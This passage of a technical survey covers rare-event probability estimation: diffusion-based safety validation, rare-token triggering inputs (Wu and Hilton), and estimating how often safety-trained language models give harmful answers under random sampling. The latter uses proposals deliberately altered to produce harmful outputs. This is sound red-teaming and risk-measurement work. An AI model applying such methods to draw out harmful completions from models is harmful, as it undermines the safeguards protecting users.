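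Delecki and colleagues measured coverage against 1,000 failures per problem from plain simulation, so the reference set should include any region with at least 0.3% of the failure probability. For the moon landing, where the failure probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, this took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. No real study could run this many simulations, but the check makes their results some of the best evidence that a generative model can cover an unfamiliar failure set with hundreds of inputs.

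Delecki and colleagues report no weighted estimate, so their work isn't evidence about estimating P. The usual weight requires the density q(x) of the finished sequence. For a diffusion model, that density is an integral with no closed form over all the noisy intermediate versions x₁, …, x_K that could have led to the finished sequence x₀. Delecki and colleagues mention only that diffusion models have the potential to compute likelihoods.

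Unbiased weights are possible without that density. Each denoising step is Gaussian, so the joint density d(x₀, …, x_K) of the whole path is known exactly. So is the density n(x₁, …, x_K | x₀) of the fixed process that adds noise during training. If each failing draw gets the weight

p(x₀) n(x₁, …, x_K | x₀) / d(x₀, …, x_K),

the average is exactly P, since n integrates to one. But these weights vary at least as much as weights based on q(x₀) would, and any mismatch between adding and removing noise accumulates over K steps and 1,200 inputs. A flow avoids this extra noise.

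*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the idea to sensor noise that makes a car crash. The trained model's failure rate was as high as 21%, and the paper compares the model's failures with those from plain simulation. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two outlying areas and too many in a fairly rare area between them. These results, like those of the F-16 study, concern the variety of failures, not their probability.

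### Why flows do not carry over to text

Language models process and generate tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A normalizing flow changes a density by stretching and squeezing space, but separate tokens have no volume to stretch. An invertible map on a finite set can only relabel its members, so it can change which token has which probability but not the probability values themselves. Small gradient steps don't work directly on tokens either, because there are no intermediate values between them.

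A language model generates text one token at a time and gives each token an exact probability, so the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. Any language model can therefore serve as a proposal with exact importance weights.

### Rare inputs to a language model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. They tested eight input distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and drew each input token independently. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could call the model 65,536 times.

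Their first proposal keeps the input tokens independent and reweights each one:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/c).

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is a gradient-based estimate of how much token xᵢ at position i raises the model's score for the target, and the constant c controls the strength of the tilt. The estimate depends on the other tokens, so the method alternates between drawing inputs and updating s. The second proposal tilts the distribution by the model's actual score for the target on the whole input, which accounts for how tokens act in combination. It draws samples with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. The independent version worked better on smaller models and the Markov chain on larger ones, where combinations probably matter more.

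Both methods beat fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail. That approach still interests Wu and Hilton because it doesn't have to find a failing input. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, no practical search could find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random would give the probability of that output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reached a less favourable conclusion on the same benchmark. For the rarest targets, the token samplers often found no triggering input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which turns a zero into a small positive number, but a user who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu instead scored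 the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, their own method, a splitting algorithm that works on activations, came first on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method guarantees that the activations it counts correspond to real text.

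The reference estimates use about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and model. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, that gives only about four hits, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting standard error at 48%. Comparing a sampler's estimate with the reference tests the total probability but cannot show which kinds of triggering input the sampler missed.

### Rare completions

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

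Their proposal is a version of the same model altered to give harmful answers more often. They choose its settings with the cross-entropy objective, using a tenth of the requests. To keep it close to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities at every token and let the original model take over after a certain number of tokens. Mixing at every token limits the importance weights less than an ordinary defensive mixture does. If half of each token's probability comes from the original, a weight can reach 2 for one token and 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 tokens. Letting the original take over after ten tokens limits the weight to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

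Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with plain estimates from 10,000, and the overall saving was a factor of 10 to 20. This comparison did not cover the rarest events, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the plain run. They also report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one model and request. That probability is too small to check with a plain run, and the estimate could be far too low if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer.

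Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not train a proposal. They tilt the distribution of whole texts by a measured property, such as how hard a text is to read. Each step of a Markov chain cuts the current text at some point, generates a new ending and accepts or rejects the result. They combine chains with different tilts to estimate the probabilities, much as in bridge sampling. Their model generates children's stories and is small enough to produce millions of them, but direct sampling can confirm the estimates only for fairly typical texts.

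Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also draw every token from the original model. Their method periodically copies partial texts that look likely to lead to the event and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. They compared it with the method of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer partial texts towards the event.

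On one toxic-story prompt with P = 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, they report errors of 1% to 4% for their better versions, 10.5% for the twisted method and 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These differences mean little, because the reference contains only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%. The spread over 40 runs is more informative. With the same number of texts (14,336), plain sampling would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The ensemble's best was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, while the two learned proposals did worse than plain sampling, at 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

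That conflicts with the savings that Angell and colleagues found, and poor tuning may be the reason. A proposal should make failures more common, but in Liu and colleagues' run of that method, disinformation requests produced harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the unaltered model.

In their most useful experiment, they set up each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the failure threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. This change raises the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, based on about 300 toxic stories in the reference run. The learned proposals gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% too low, while every version of the ensemble method came within 15%. An ideal proposal for the first threshold would have done worse than the trained ones because it never produces a story that scores below 5. Its estimate would have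 stayed at 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, with zero variance.
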